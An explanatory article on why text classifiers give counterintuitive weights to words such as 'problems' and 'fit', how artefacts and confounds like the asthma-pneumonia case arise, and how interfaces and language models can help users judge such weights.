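# Explaining counterintuitive words in text classifiers: how interfaces help users judge them

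## What makes a word counterintuitive evidence, and why do classifiers learn it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. Spam filters do this with email, and companies use similar programs to sort product reviews into positive and negative, which is called sentiment classification. Many text classifiers work word by word. Each word in a review counts towards one category, by an amount the program calculated from thousands of earlier reviews. The category is usually the one a reader would expect, so "great" counts towards positive. But in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained such classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" also counted towards positive, while "fit" counted towards negative in reviews of car products.

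Neither result is a mistake. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", where the neighbouring words reverse the meaning, so "problems" often appears when there was no trouble. With "fit", it matters more which customers mention it. Qu and colleagues explain that fitting is the least a car part should do, so buyers expect it and seldom praise it. Buyers whose part did not fit have good reason to say so.

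### How a classifier gets its word weights

A classifier learns from a labelled training set, a collection of texts whose categories are already known. Online reviews come with labels because customers give star ratings. Qu and colleagues counted one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive. They trained a separate classifier for each of five kinds of product, each on 200,000 reviews, half of them positive.

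The program then has to turn each review into numbers. It usually does this by listing every word in the collection and counting how often each one occurs in the review. The result is a long row of numbers, nearly all of them zero, that doesn't record word order. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, part of the user guide to a popular Python library for machine learning, shows that "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" produce identical rows.

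Developers often adjust these counts in two ways. Before counting, they may delete stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "to". The textbook for NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, describes stopwords as words with little content of their own, whose presence does not help to tell one text from another. After counting, developers often apply TF-IDF weighting, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". This multiplies a word's count in a review by a factor that gets smaller the more reviews contain the word. In the default version that scikit-learn documents, the factor is

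$$\text{idf}(t) = \ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1$$

where *n* is the number of reviews and df(*t*) is the number of reviews that contain the word *t*. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word that occurs in all of them gets a factor of 1, a word that occurs in 100 gets 3.29, and a word that occurs in only five gets 6.12. The software then rescales each review's numbers so that their squares add up to 1. This means that a word weighs more in a short review than in a long one: if "problems" is one of three equally weighted words, its value is about 0.58, and if it is one of fifty, about 0.14.

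Logistic regression, the method that Qu and colleagues used, turns these values into a probability. It gives each word a coefficient, which is a positive or negative weight, and multiplies that coefficient by the word's value in the review. It adds up the results, together with a constant called the intercept:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability that the review is positive, *b*₀ is the intercept, each *x* is a word's value and each other *b* is that word's coefficient. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a positive review. It is 0 when *p* is 50%, about +1.10 when *p* is 75% (odds of three to one) and about −1.10 when *p* is 25%. So a word moves the prediction towards positive if its coefficient is positive and towards negative if its coefficient is negative. Training finds the intercept and coefficients that make the known labels as probable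 as possible.

To see where a coefficient comes from, suppose that "problems" occurs in 60 of 500 positive reviews and 40 of 500 negative ones.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "problems" | 60 | 40 |
| Do not contain it | 440 | 460 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the word's value be 1 if a review contains it and 0 if not, and let the model use no other word. Among the reviews without "problems", the odds of a positive label are 440 to 460, so the intercept is ln(440/460), or about −0.04. Among the reviews with the word, the odds are 60 to 40, so the intercept plus the coefficient must equal ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Subtracting one from the other gives the coefficient:

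$$b = \ln\frac{60/40}{440/460} \approx +0.45$$

This model gives a review that contains "problems" a 60% chance of being positive, and any other review a 49% chance. The word is therefore fairly weak evidence of a positive review, and its meaning played no part in the calculation. The classifier learns a positive weight for "problems" because, as with every other word, the weight helps to reproduce the labels.

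A real classifier sums the contributions of thousands of words. Each word's coefficient is the change in the log-odds when that word's value goes up by 1 and all the other values stay the same. This can differ from the coefficient the word would get on its own, occasionally in sign. Software commonly adds a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which helps keep rare words from getting too much weight.

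### What single words leave out

The +0.45 combines two different groups of reviews. Suppose that 51 of the 100 reviews with "problems" use it after a negation, as in "no problems", and that 48 of those 51 are positive. The other 49 use it in other phrases, such as "problems with the zipper", and 12 of them are positive and 37 negative. A model with a separate entry for each use would give the negated use a coefficient of about +2.82 and the other use about −1.08, which are the signs most people would expect. The single-word model has one entry for both uses, so the sign of its coefficient depends on how common each use is and how strongly each is associated with positive or negative reviews.

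Stopword removal makes the loss more complete. Qu and colleagues removed stopwords and cite both NLTK and scikit-learn, though they do not specify which list they used. Both toolkits' lists include "no" and "not". The list in scikit-learn's *stop_words.py* (version 0.18) also has "never" and "without". The NLTK list, which Stack Abuse's *Removing Stop Words from Strings in Python* prints in full, lacks "without" but has "did", which the scikit-learn list lacks. The results are a little haphazard:

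| What the customer wrote | What is left after scikit-learn's list | What is left after NLTK's list |
|---|---|---|
| no more problems | problems | problems |
| without any problems | problems | without problems |
| did not fit | did fit | fit |

So with either list "no problems" reaches the model as "problems", and with one of them "did not fit" turns into its opposite. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists and found that most of them remove "not". They also point out that scikit-learn splits "doesn't" at the apostrophe, but its stopword list does not contain "doesn". A trace of the negation therefore remains when a customer types "doesn't fit", but not when a customer types "does not fit".

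Taking "no" off the stopword list would not solve the puzzle. "No" would become one more entry in the row, with its own coefficient, but the row would still not record whether "no" stood next to "problems" or three sentences away. To capture that, a developer has to add pairs of words as entries or mark the negated words in some way.

*Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), an early study of sentiment classification, tested negation tags and word pairs on 1,400 film reviews. The study used no stopword list, and it tagged every word between a negation such as "didn't" and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" and "not good" produced different entries. In preliminary tests, removing the tags had a negligible but, on average, slightly harmful effect. Adding word pairs did not help either, as the best classifier's accuracy went from 82.9% to 82.7%. Part of the reason may be that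 1,400 reviews are too few to estimate weights for thousands of word pairs. But it is also likely that the single words already carried much of the same information. If customers mostly write "problems" to report that they had none, a positive weight on "problems" captures much of what an entry for "no problems" would. The classifier can then be fairly accurate without representing negation, but the weight on "problems" has a counterintuitive sign.

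The case for removing stopwords is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Reviews* (2020) found that classifiers performed worse after NLTK's stopwords were removed. In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) tested three common lists on US Supreme Court opinions, in twelve combinations of list, task and settings. Accuracy fell in all twelve, although none of the drops was statistically significant and the tests overlapped heavily. Dickinson also explains that people still use TF-IDF and logistic regression, even though neural models lead the benchmarks for legal text, because the word weights are themselves the finding in much legal research and logistic regression lets a reader look them up. Misunderstanding those weights is therefore a serious problem.

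### Explaining a classifier and explaining a prediction

A feature importance explanation is a statement or highlight that shows a user which words matter to a classifier ("feature" is the field's term for an input, here a word). A global explanation describes the classifier as a whole. For logistic regression, it can be a list of the words with the largest positive and negative coefficients. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and typically highlights the words in a review that contributed most to it. In logistic regression, a word's contribution is its coefficient times its value. For models whose weights can't be read this directly, methods such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients estimate how much each word contributed.

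Counterintuitive words cause trouble in both global and local explanations, and they can look worse in local ones. Imagine a larger model with an intercept of −0.04, a coefficient of +0.45 for "problems" and one of −1.90 for "refund". A customer writes "constant problems, want a refund". If the other words carry no weight and these two each have a feature value of 1, the log-odds are −1.49, which is an 18% chance that the review is positive. The classifier gets the review right, but a local explanation would highlight "problems" as evidence of a happy customer. Someone who sees "problems" marked as positive in a global list might at least think of "no problems", whereas the local highlight appears in a sentence that seems to contradict it.

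### When a word counts as counterintuitive

Qu and colleagues call a word an "unintuitive feature" if it is predictive for the model, generalises to test data, and is unintuitive to a human.

For the first condition, they kept the 200 words with the highest coefficients and the 200 with the lowest for each kind of product, which excluded words with only a weak association in either direction.

The second condition excludes accidents. If a training set contains enough rare words, some will appear mostly in positive reviews by chance, and a classifier that relies on them will do badly on new texts. Qu and colleagues tested each classifier on 10,000 further reviews, and every classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.90. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the texts in a category and seldom puts other texts there.) A good overall score does not show that every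 word is reliable, so for the main part of their experiment they kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. Such a word could still be an artefact, meaning that its link to the category comes from a quirk of data collection that affects both the training and test texts.

"Great" and "terrible" meet the first two conditions, as "problems" does, but they fail the third because nobody needs to ask why "terrible" predicts a bad review. The third condition depends on the reader, so a coefficient that puzzles one person could seem obvious to another, such as a mechanic who has returned many parts. It also covers words that people would not expect to lean either way, such as "minutes". Qu and colleagues found that "minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, where customers describe a quick installation, and negative reviews of pet products, where they describe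 how soon something broke.

*Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) distinguishes a word's prior polarity, the positive or negative tone it has out of context, from its contextual polarity, the tone of the phrase in which it appears. The two can differ because of negation or because of the topic. For example, "cool" is praise for a car but criticism of somebody's manner. A person who sees a word on its own has little but its prior polarity to judge it by, whereas the coefficient reflects how thousands of customers used the word in context. The coefficient matches the prior polarity of "great" but not that of "problems".

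People are not especially good at guessing which words will be useful, either. Pang and colleagues asked two computer science students to pick words that would separate good film reviews from bad ones. The students chose words such as "dazzling", "brilliant", "awful" and "boring". Counting those words classified 58% of the reviews correctly with one student's list and 64% with the other's, compared with 50% for guessing. A third list of similar length, drawn up after a look at word frequencies, reached 69%, though the comparison somewhat favours it because that look included the test reviews. The third list had "still" as a positive word and the question mark as a negative one, and the researchers doubted anyone would have proposed these by introspection alone. Both make sense afterwards, since reviewers who liked a film may write "Still, though, it was worth seeing", and those who disliked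 it may ask what the director was thinking.

### What a list of important words leaves open

Explanations are hard to design because a word like "still" makes sense once users see the sentence it came from, but a list of important words doesn't include that sentence. A user who reads that "problems" predicts positive reviews already knows that the word matters and wants to know why. The coefficient can't show why, because a positive number is equally compatible with customers writing "no problems", a quirk in the data, or a programming error that swapped the labels.

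When people aren't told why a word is predictive, they tend to come up with a reason themselves. Qu and colleagues point to an experiment by Hendrik Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as predictive. Participants still came up with reasons for them. A user's having a plausible reason in mind is therefore poor evidence that the explanation worked.

One remedy is to explain pairs of words instead of single ones, which would link "no" to "problems". Qu and colleagues argue that this resolves little beyond simple cases such as negation. "Fit", for example, has a negative weight partly because satisfied buyers leave the word out, and highlighting words in a single review can't show what other reviews omit. The user needs some view of how the word is used across the training set.

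Qu and colleagues built three displays to explain counterintuitive words. The first, the label distribution, is a pie chart showing what share of the training reviews containing the word are positive and what share are negative. The second, the example display, lists 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contain the word. The third shows contextual patterns, which are short recurring phrases around the word, such as "no more problems" on the positive side and "problems with" on the negative side.

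## When is a counterintuitive word sound evidence, and when is it a fault?

The three displays can help a user see why a word got its weight, but whether the classifier should have that weight is a separate question. The weight for "problems" is justified, at least for sorting product reviews, because pleased customers write "no problems" and will presumably keep doing so. Other words look just as odd in a list of coefficients but get their weight from a flaw in the data. Some patterns are real but would still do harm if anyone acted on them.

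Qu and colleagues partly answer this question by distinguishing words that predict a label because of overfitting or anomalies in the training data from words that reflect something real but hard to see. They studied only the second kind. Yet the puzzling examples they collect from earlier research call for quite different responses. These examples include "posting" as a sign of atheism, "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review, and asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia.

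### "Posting" as a sign of atheism

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of about 18,000 messages from online discussion groups. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the posts in the collection that it had not trained on. But when LIME picked out the words behind one prediction, they included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were about atheism.

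The word "posting", which the classifier associates with atheism, comes from "NNTP-Posting-Host", a line in the message header that names the computer a post came from. scikit-learn's *Real world datasets* explains that headers like this one are more common in some newsgroups than in others, and that they help to distinguish almost every group in the collection. "Posting" is therefore an artefact of how these messages were stored, and a classifier that relies on it has learned very little about religion.

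Rare words that a classifier has overfitted to can look as strange in a list of coefficients as words from a header. The difference matters for testing because headers recur in new texts, while a chance link between a rare word and a label seldom does.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The best-known example of a true but dangerous pattern comes from medicine, where the inputs are entries in a patient's record instead of words. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

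Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked doctors about a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than the average patient.

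The data therefore recorded the risk with treatment, while the decision about admission depended on the risk without it. Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home and 6% die in intensive care. About 11% of all patients in the data died, so a model trained on the 6% will rank asthmatics as lower-risk than average. That prediction is accurate only while they receive intensive care, and if a hospital uses it to send them home, their risk of death rises to 25%.

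The researchers decided against using the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no good way to find other patterns like this that it had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive value. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on data from 9,847 of these patients. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for similar reasons.

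Caruana recommends keeping asthma in the data and editing the finished model, rather than deleting asthma from the data. A likely reason is that other variables, such as wheezing, would take over part of asthma's effect if it were missing.

### What the tests can establish

Held-out accuracy is the usual check, and it detects overfitting well. It is nearly useless for detecting artefacts, because held-out texts from the same source share them. In scikit-learn's guide, a simple classifier trained on four of the newsgroups gets an F1 score of 0.88 on the test posts. The score drops to 0.77 when headers, signatures and quoted passages are removed from those posts. The artefacts persisted even though the test posts were written later than the training posts. Held-out accuracy would not have exposed the asthma problem either, since the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

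In an ablation test, a researcher trains the classifier with and without one word and compares the results on held-out texts. Suppose that removing "problems" changes 40 of 10,000 predictions, 30 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about once in 450 trials, so the word almost certainly helps, even though removing it lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The test shows that the word carries some information that the remaining words don't replace. It doesn't show where that information comes from, and "posting" could easily pass the same test.

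A word can also matter a lot to a classifier even if removing it in an ablation test has little effect. "Posting" and "host" come from the same header line, so if a researcher removes one of them, the classifier can still use the other. Each may look dispensable when tested alone.

Artefacts are much easier to catch with data from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to compare the original classifier with one trained on posts with many of the suspect words removed.

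| | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Classifier trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier did only slightly better on the web pages than the 50% expected from guessing. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

Still, the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 percentage points of accuracy on the web pages. Some artefacts may have survived the cleaning, but web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in length, style and vocabulary, and a fall in accuracy doesn't separate these causes. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether a model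 wrongly answers "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The model was right 56.2% of the time on one set of sentence pairs designed to catch this error, and 93.6% of the time on another. The harder set also contained constructions that were rare in the training data, so its low score reflected not only reliance on shared words.

Data from another source can have the same problem. If a second hospital also sends asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, its data would show that they seldom die of it.

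The remaining check is to read the texts, which can explain a word's influence when an accuracy score cannot. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, "caltech" is among the five most influential words for atheism, and "Keith" is the most influential. The example program prints the first training post that contains "caltech". In that post, someone quotes a frequent poster named Keith, whose email address includes the word.

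Reading works less well when a word is common and its link to a label is weak, because a few dozen texts will look unremarkable. It also can't reveal what the texts leave out. The asthma rule, for example, made sense only to people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

Rejecting whatever looks irrelevant is not enough either. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no background in machine learning to delete words that seemed unrelated to the topic. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. This probably worked because so many of the odd words in the newsgroup posts were artefacts. People who followed the same instruction with product reviews might well delete "fit" and "minutes", which would make the classifier worse.

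### Sound for which texts?

"Minutes" counts towards a positive classification in the classifier for car products and a negative one in the classifier for pet products, and both weights are reasonable. But if a company used the car classifier on reviews of pet toys, "minutes" in "didn't last 5 minutes" would count towards a positive classification. Qu and colleagues tested each classifier on reviews of the kind of product it was trained on, which is the right test if the classifier will be used only on those products but can't detect this kind of failure.

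Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* that many sentiment words are positive in some domains and negative in others. A word's sentiment can also change over time, though usually too slowly for a company to need to worry about it. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* that more than 5% of English words with a positive or negative tone switched to the opposite tone over 150 years.

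A word can even change direction within one product category. In the invented figures used earlier for "problems", 48 of 51 negated uses and 12 of 49 other uses were in positive reviews, or 60% overall. If a faulty batch doubles the number of other uses, and the same proportion of them are in positive reviews, the share of positive reviews among those with "problems" falls to 72 of 149, or 48%. The word is then no longer a sign of satisfaction, even though customers use it in the same way as before.

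### Should a single word count at all?

So far a word's link to a label has counted as sound if it comes from how people write. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for a much stricter standard, that no single word should carry any information about the label in a language understanding task. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so judges the whole sentence. If a classifier can score well by counting "amazing", its score is little evidence that it can combine words into a meaning.

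They call a task a competency problem if every word on its own leaves the labels equally likely. With two labels, the probability of a positive label given any one word must be 0.5. Real data depart from this, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as a kind of selective discarding. Imagine a balanced pool of texts from which people throw out negative texts containing a certain word with probability *r*. For every positive text with the word that they keep, they keep on average 1 − *r* negative ones, so the positive share becomes

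$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The 60% share for "problems" corresponds to *r* = 1/3. Collecting more texts in the same way makes the estimate of 60% more precise but doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

Gardner and colleagues call any statistically detectable link between a word and a label an artefact. This is broader than the usual meaning, and covers "amazing" as well as "posting". It also covers a great many words in large datasets, because weaker links become detectable as a word occurs more often. With their correction for testing 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times in a two-label task must appear with one label about 75% of the time to count, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 52.5%. In a large inference dataset, they found that even "for" and "to" had detectable links. When they gave single words to a neural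 model trained on that dataset, the words most strongly tied to a label raised the label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with the words least tied to it.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost no natural collection of texts could meet this standard. "Delicious" would be uninformative only if complaints contained "isn't delicious" as often as praise contained "is delicious". Because nearly every word fails, the standard can't identify the harmful ones. Eisenstein compares "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing", supposing that reviewers like pizza, so both words predict positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Telling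 the two words apart requires knowledge of the language and the task.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction between irrelevant words and words that are necessary but not sufficient. The word "posting" in a header is irrelevant because deleting it doesn't change the post's topic. But "5 minutes to install" changes from praise to a complaint if "minutes" becomes "hours", and "did not fit" becomes close to praise if "fit" becomes "break". On this view, a classifier should use such words, and is at fault only if it ignores the other words that determine their meaning.

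I don't think a company that wants to sort reviews needs a classifier with full linguistic competence. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is only accurate classification.

That concession settles most of the dispute, which is largely about what a test score should measure. The stricter view still contains a fair warning that, in single-word models, a weight that is sound across thousands of reviews will be wrong in some of them, such as those that complain of "constant problems".

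### Does the word predict the label, and should the system use it?

A user looking at a counterintuitive word may want to know whether it predicts the label in texts like the training texts, or whether the system should use it. Counts, held-out accuracy and ablation tests help answer the first question. The second also depends on how the data came about and what people will do with the predictions. Caruana points out that an insurer could reasonably use the low death rate among asthmatics to plan its spending, because it needs to know how many patients will survive under normal care. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use it.

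Users can easily mistake strong evidence that a word predicts a class for evidence that the system should use it. A pie chart for "posting" would be 99% atheism, which looks far more convincing than a 60% share for "problems". In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) describe the general risk that users accept an explanation without noticing that the system behind it is faulty. Qu and colleagues asked their participants about both prediction and use. Since every word had passed an ablation test, they counted "yes" as the correct answer on whether the system should treat the word as strong evidence. That is reasonable for words like "problems" in product reviews, but the same rule would have marked "yes" as correct for "posting".

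## Can a system predict which words will puzzle people?

Some of the words that matter most to a classifier, such as "great" and "terrible", need no explanation. If a system could predict which of the other words will puzzle people, an interface could add a pie chart or example reviews only to those.

Riveiro (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, lists mental load, information overload and lost time among the effects of needless explanations. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that non-experts who generally trust a system, such as a household robot, mostly ask for an explanation when it has surprised them.

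In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill (2021) studied the role of surprise by showing 181 participants how a text classifier had categorised various texts, along with explanations. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the chosen category, and counterfactual ones gave the reasons for choosing it instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and that counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs. Factual explanations did suit expected outputs, but neither type suited unexpected ones, although the counterfactual explanations seemed to contain some of what people needed.

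Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what they would want explained. One group chose from a list, and another, of 55 people, answered in their own words. When the output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and the others wanted a factual one. When it didn't match, their preferences varied. Participants who answered in their own words slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's inner workings led to the output. Those who chose from a list agreed less. Knowing what users expect therefore helps a designer decide when to give an explanation, but is much less help in deciding what to explain.

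Both studies were about surprising categories for whole texts. Someone can agree that a review is positive and still wonder why the word "problems" counted as evidence for that, so the findings may not apply exactly to surprising words.

### Scoring what people expect

To find the surprising words, Qu and colleagues needed to know both a word's coefficient and the sentiment people would expect it to have. Asking people about every word would have taken a lot of work, so they used BART, a language model old and small by current standards.

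BART can estimate whether one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. A developer can use this to classify a review such as "The strap broke in a week". The model scores how well "This review is positive" and "This review is negative" each follow from the review, and the developer picks the category with the higher score. Researchers call this a zero-shot classifier because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

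For single words, Qu and colleagues used the sentence "In Amazon reviews of [category] products, word *w* is *y*", where *w* is the word and *y* is "positive" or "negative". They call the resulting probability of a positive label $P_z(\text{positive} \mid w)$. The probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. Suppose BART's raw entailment score is 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The usual formula for turning such scores into probabilities gives

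$$P_z(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.82$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the raw scores. Scores of −3.0 and −4.5 would also give 0.82, even though both labels would fit the word poorly. A high probability can therefore mean either that a word sounds clearly positive or only that "negative" fits it even worse than "positive" does.

The next step compares this probability with the sign of the word's coefficient:

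| Sentiment the classifier links to the word | Probability of "positive" from BART | What people probably expect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.2 | Negative, as with "problems" |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Positive, as with "fit" |
| Either | 0.2 to 0.8 | No clear sentiment |

Qu and colleagues drew 40 words for each kind of product from those that met one of these conditions and passed the ablation test. Half of the 40 predicted positive reviews and half predicted negative ones. They also used BART to select phrases for the contextual patterns display.

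### Comparing the scores with people's answers

To check whether BART's probabilities reflect human expectations, Qu and colleagues sampled 120 words for each of the five kinds of product, 600 in all, with probabilities from low to high. Five people judged each word. They had to say, going only by intuition, which sentiment it was more likely to convey in reviews of that kind of product, and could answer "positive", "negative" or "not sure". The human score counts "not sure" as half a vote for positive:

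$$P_u(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} + 0.5\,n_{\text{not sure}}}{5}$$

If one judge answers "positive", two answer "not sure" and two answer "negative", the score is (1 + 0.5 × 2)/5 = 0.4. Across the 600 words, the Pearson correlation between the human scores and BART's probabilities was 0.9125. (A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

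This is strong evidence that BART can rank words from those that sound negative to those that sound positive. It is weaker evidence that the method picks out puzzling words, partly because very different sets of answers can produce the same human score:

| Positive | Not sure | Negative | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The judges disagree about the first word. It might be "heavy", which some people would take to mean sturdy and others hard to carry. If the classifier links the word to positive reviews, two judges will see nothing odd and two will be surprised. All five judges are unsure about the second word, so they might all want to know why it matters. An interface given only the 0.5 score can't distinguish the two cases.

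The correlation also doesn't show how often the method is wrong at the cut-offs. If every human score were exactly 0.25 plus half of BART's probability, the correlation would be 1, but a word at the 0.2 cut-off would have a human score of 0.35, which is hardly a clear expectation of negative sentiment. Real scores also don't fit a straight line exactly. If the human scores were spread about evenly from 0 to 1, a correlation of 0.9125 would mean a typical error of about 0.12, enough to put many words near a cut-off on the wrong side.

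A more direct test would count the words with a probability below 0.2 that most judges called negative. Qu and colleagues had the judges' answers to do this, but they report no error rate at the cut-offs.

The judges also didn't rate any of the words used in the main experiment, because the researchers excluded the 600 validation words from it. The evidence about the experiment's words is indirect. Participants who saw no explanatory display guessed the classifier's sentiment correctly for 50% of them, and Qu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the words were counterintuitive. The selection clearly excluded most obvious words, since participants would have guessed nearly all of those correctly. But if every word had contradicted their expectations, they would have scored close to zero. A result of 50% fits words that suggest no sentiment, or a mixture of surprising words and fairly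 obvious ones.

People can also expect a different sentiment from the one the classifier learned without being puzzled by the difference. The judges said what they thought a word conveyed, but nobody told them what the classifier had learned or asked whether it made sense. Someone who expects "problems" to be negative might immediately think of "no problems" and need no further help.

The judges were English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had shopped online and written reviews. People who have never written a review may find more of the words puzzling.

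### Language models as stand-ins for people

Qu and colleagues suggest that a language model could act as a "surrogate average user" to detect when people will need further explanation. Psychologists' work on word ratings gives this idea some support. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports correlations above 0.9 between language models' estimates and new human ratings of English words for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how exciting it is). *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that language models generally matched people better on these two qualities than on dominance or on how masculine or feminine a word seems. Expected sentiment is close to valence, so BART probably had one of the easier judgements to imitate. Estimating whether people would associate a word with fake reviews could be harder.

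*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* also explains that inconsistent human ratings limit how high such a correlation can go. The maximum is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which measures their consistency from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.9125 therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.83. With five judges per word, any two judges' answers would have to correlate at about 0.5 on average to reach that reliability. So the judges must have agreed fairly well overall, perhaps because many of the 600 words were obvious. Five answers are still few for an individual word. According to the guide, 10 to 20 raters are enough in most cases.

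Language models reproduce people's average ratings better than their disagreements. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) ran twenty separate sessions with each model, including the 2024 model GPT-4o, and treated each session as a participant. On one set of images, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but its ratings varied less between sessions than people's did between individuals. The results for words were similar, so running a model repeatedly is an unreliable way to find the words people disagree about.

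The average may also reflect people unlike a given user. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphor ratings, cites evidence that language models match children and participants from outside Europe less well, and notes that most people in rating studies were university students. A developer could instruct a model to answer as a member of a particular group, but according to research summarised in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), the wording of the instruction can affect how well the model matches the group and how stereotyped its answers are.

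Context also makes prediction harder, especially for local explanations, where the user sees a highlighted word inside a review. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) compared expectations in sentences such as one about Mary digging with a shovel or a fork. A fork is normally the less likely tool, but people expect it more once the text has described Mary as surprising, and language models showed the same shift. In sentences like "What Mary digs with is…", however, most of the models' results went in the opposite direction to people's. A good estimate of what people expect from a word on its own may therefore not hold when the word appears in a sentence.

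Given these uncertainties, an interface should keep explanations available even for words that a language model rates as obvious. It could open the explanations automatically for words that will probably puzzle people and put a link beside the others. If a prediction were wrong, the user would only have to click a link or spend a few seconds reading an unneeded explanation.

### Asking a language model to find the surprises

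BART only estimated the expected sentiment, and a fixed rule compared that estimate with the coefficient. Other researchers have used a language model for the whole task of spotting odd behaviour. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 examine the kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia, in which each variable has its own curve. They gave GPT-4 the curves one at a time as lists of numbers, told it to look for abnormal patterns, and then had it summarise and rate the surprises.

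Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, first tested whether GPT-4 could read such curves. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. In the pneumonia model, it identified a fall in the predicted risk of death at very high levels of creatinine, even though high levels of this substance in the blood usually indicate worse health. GPT-4 suggested that there might be too few such patients to learn from, or that they might have received more intensive care. A clinician rated this answer accurate and potentially useful. But the two explanations call for different responses, as an overfitted word and the asthma pattern do, and the curve alone doesn't show which is right.

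A language model's explanation might reflect what was in its training data about a subject instead of the model being explained. Bordt and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts survival on the Titanic by swapping the effects of being male and female. GPT-4 correctly reported that the altered model favored men and called the finding counterintuitive. The researchers still recommend treating such answers as hypotheses for experts to verify.

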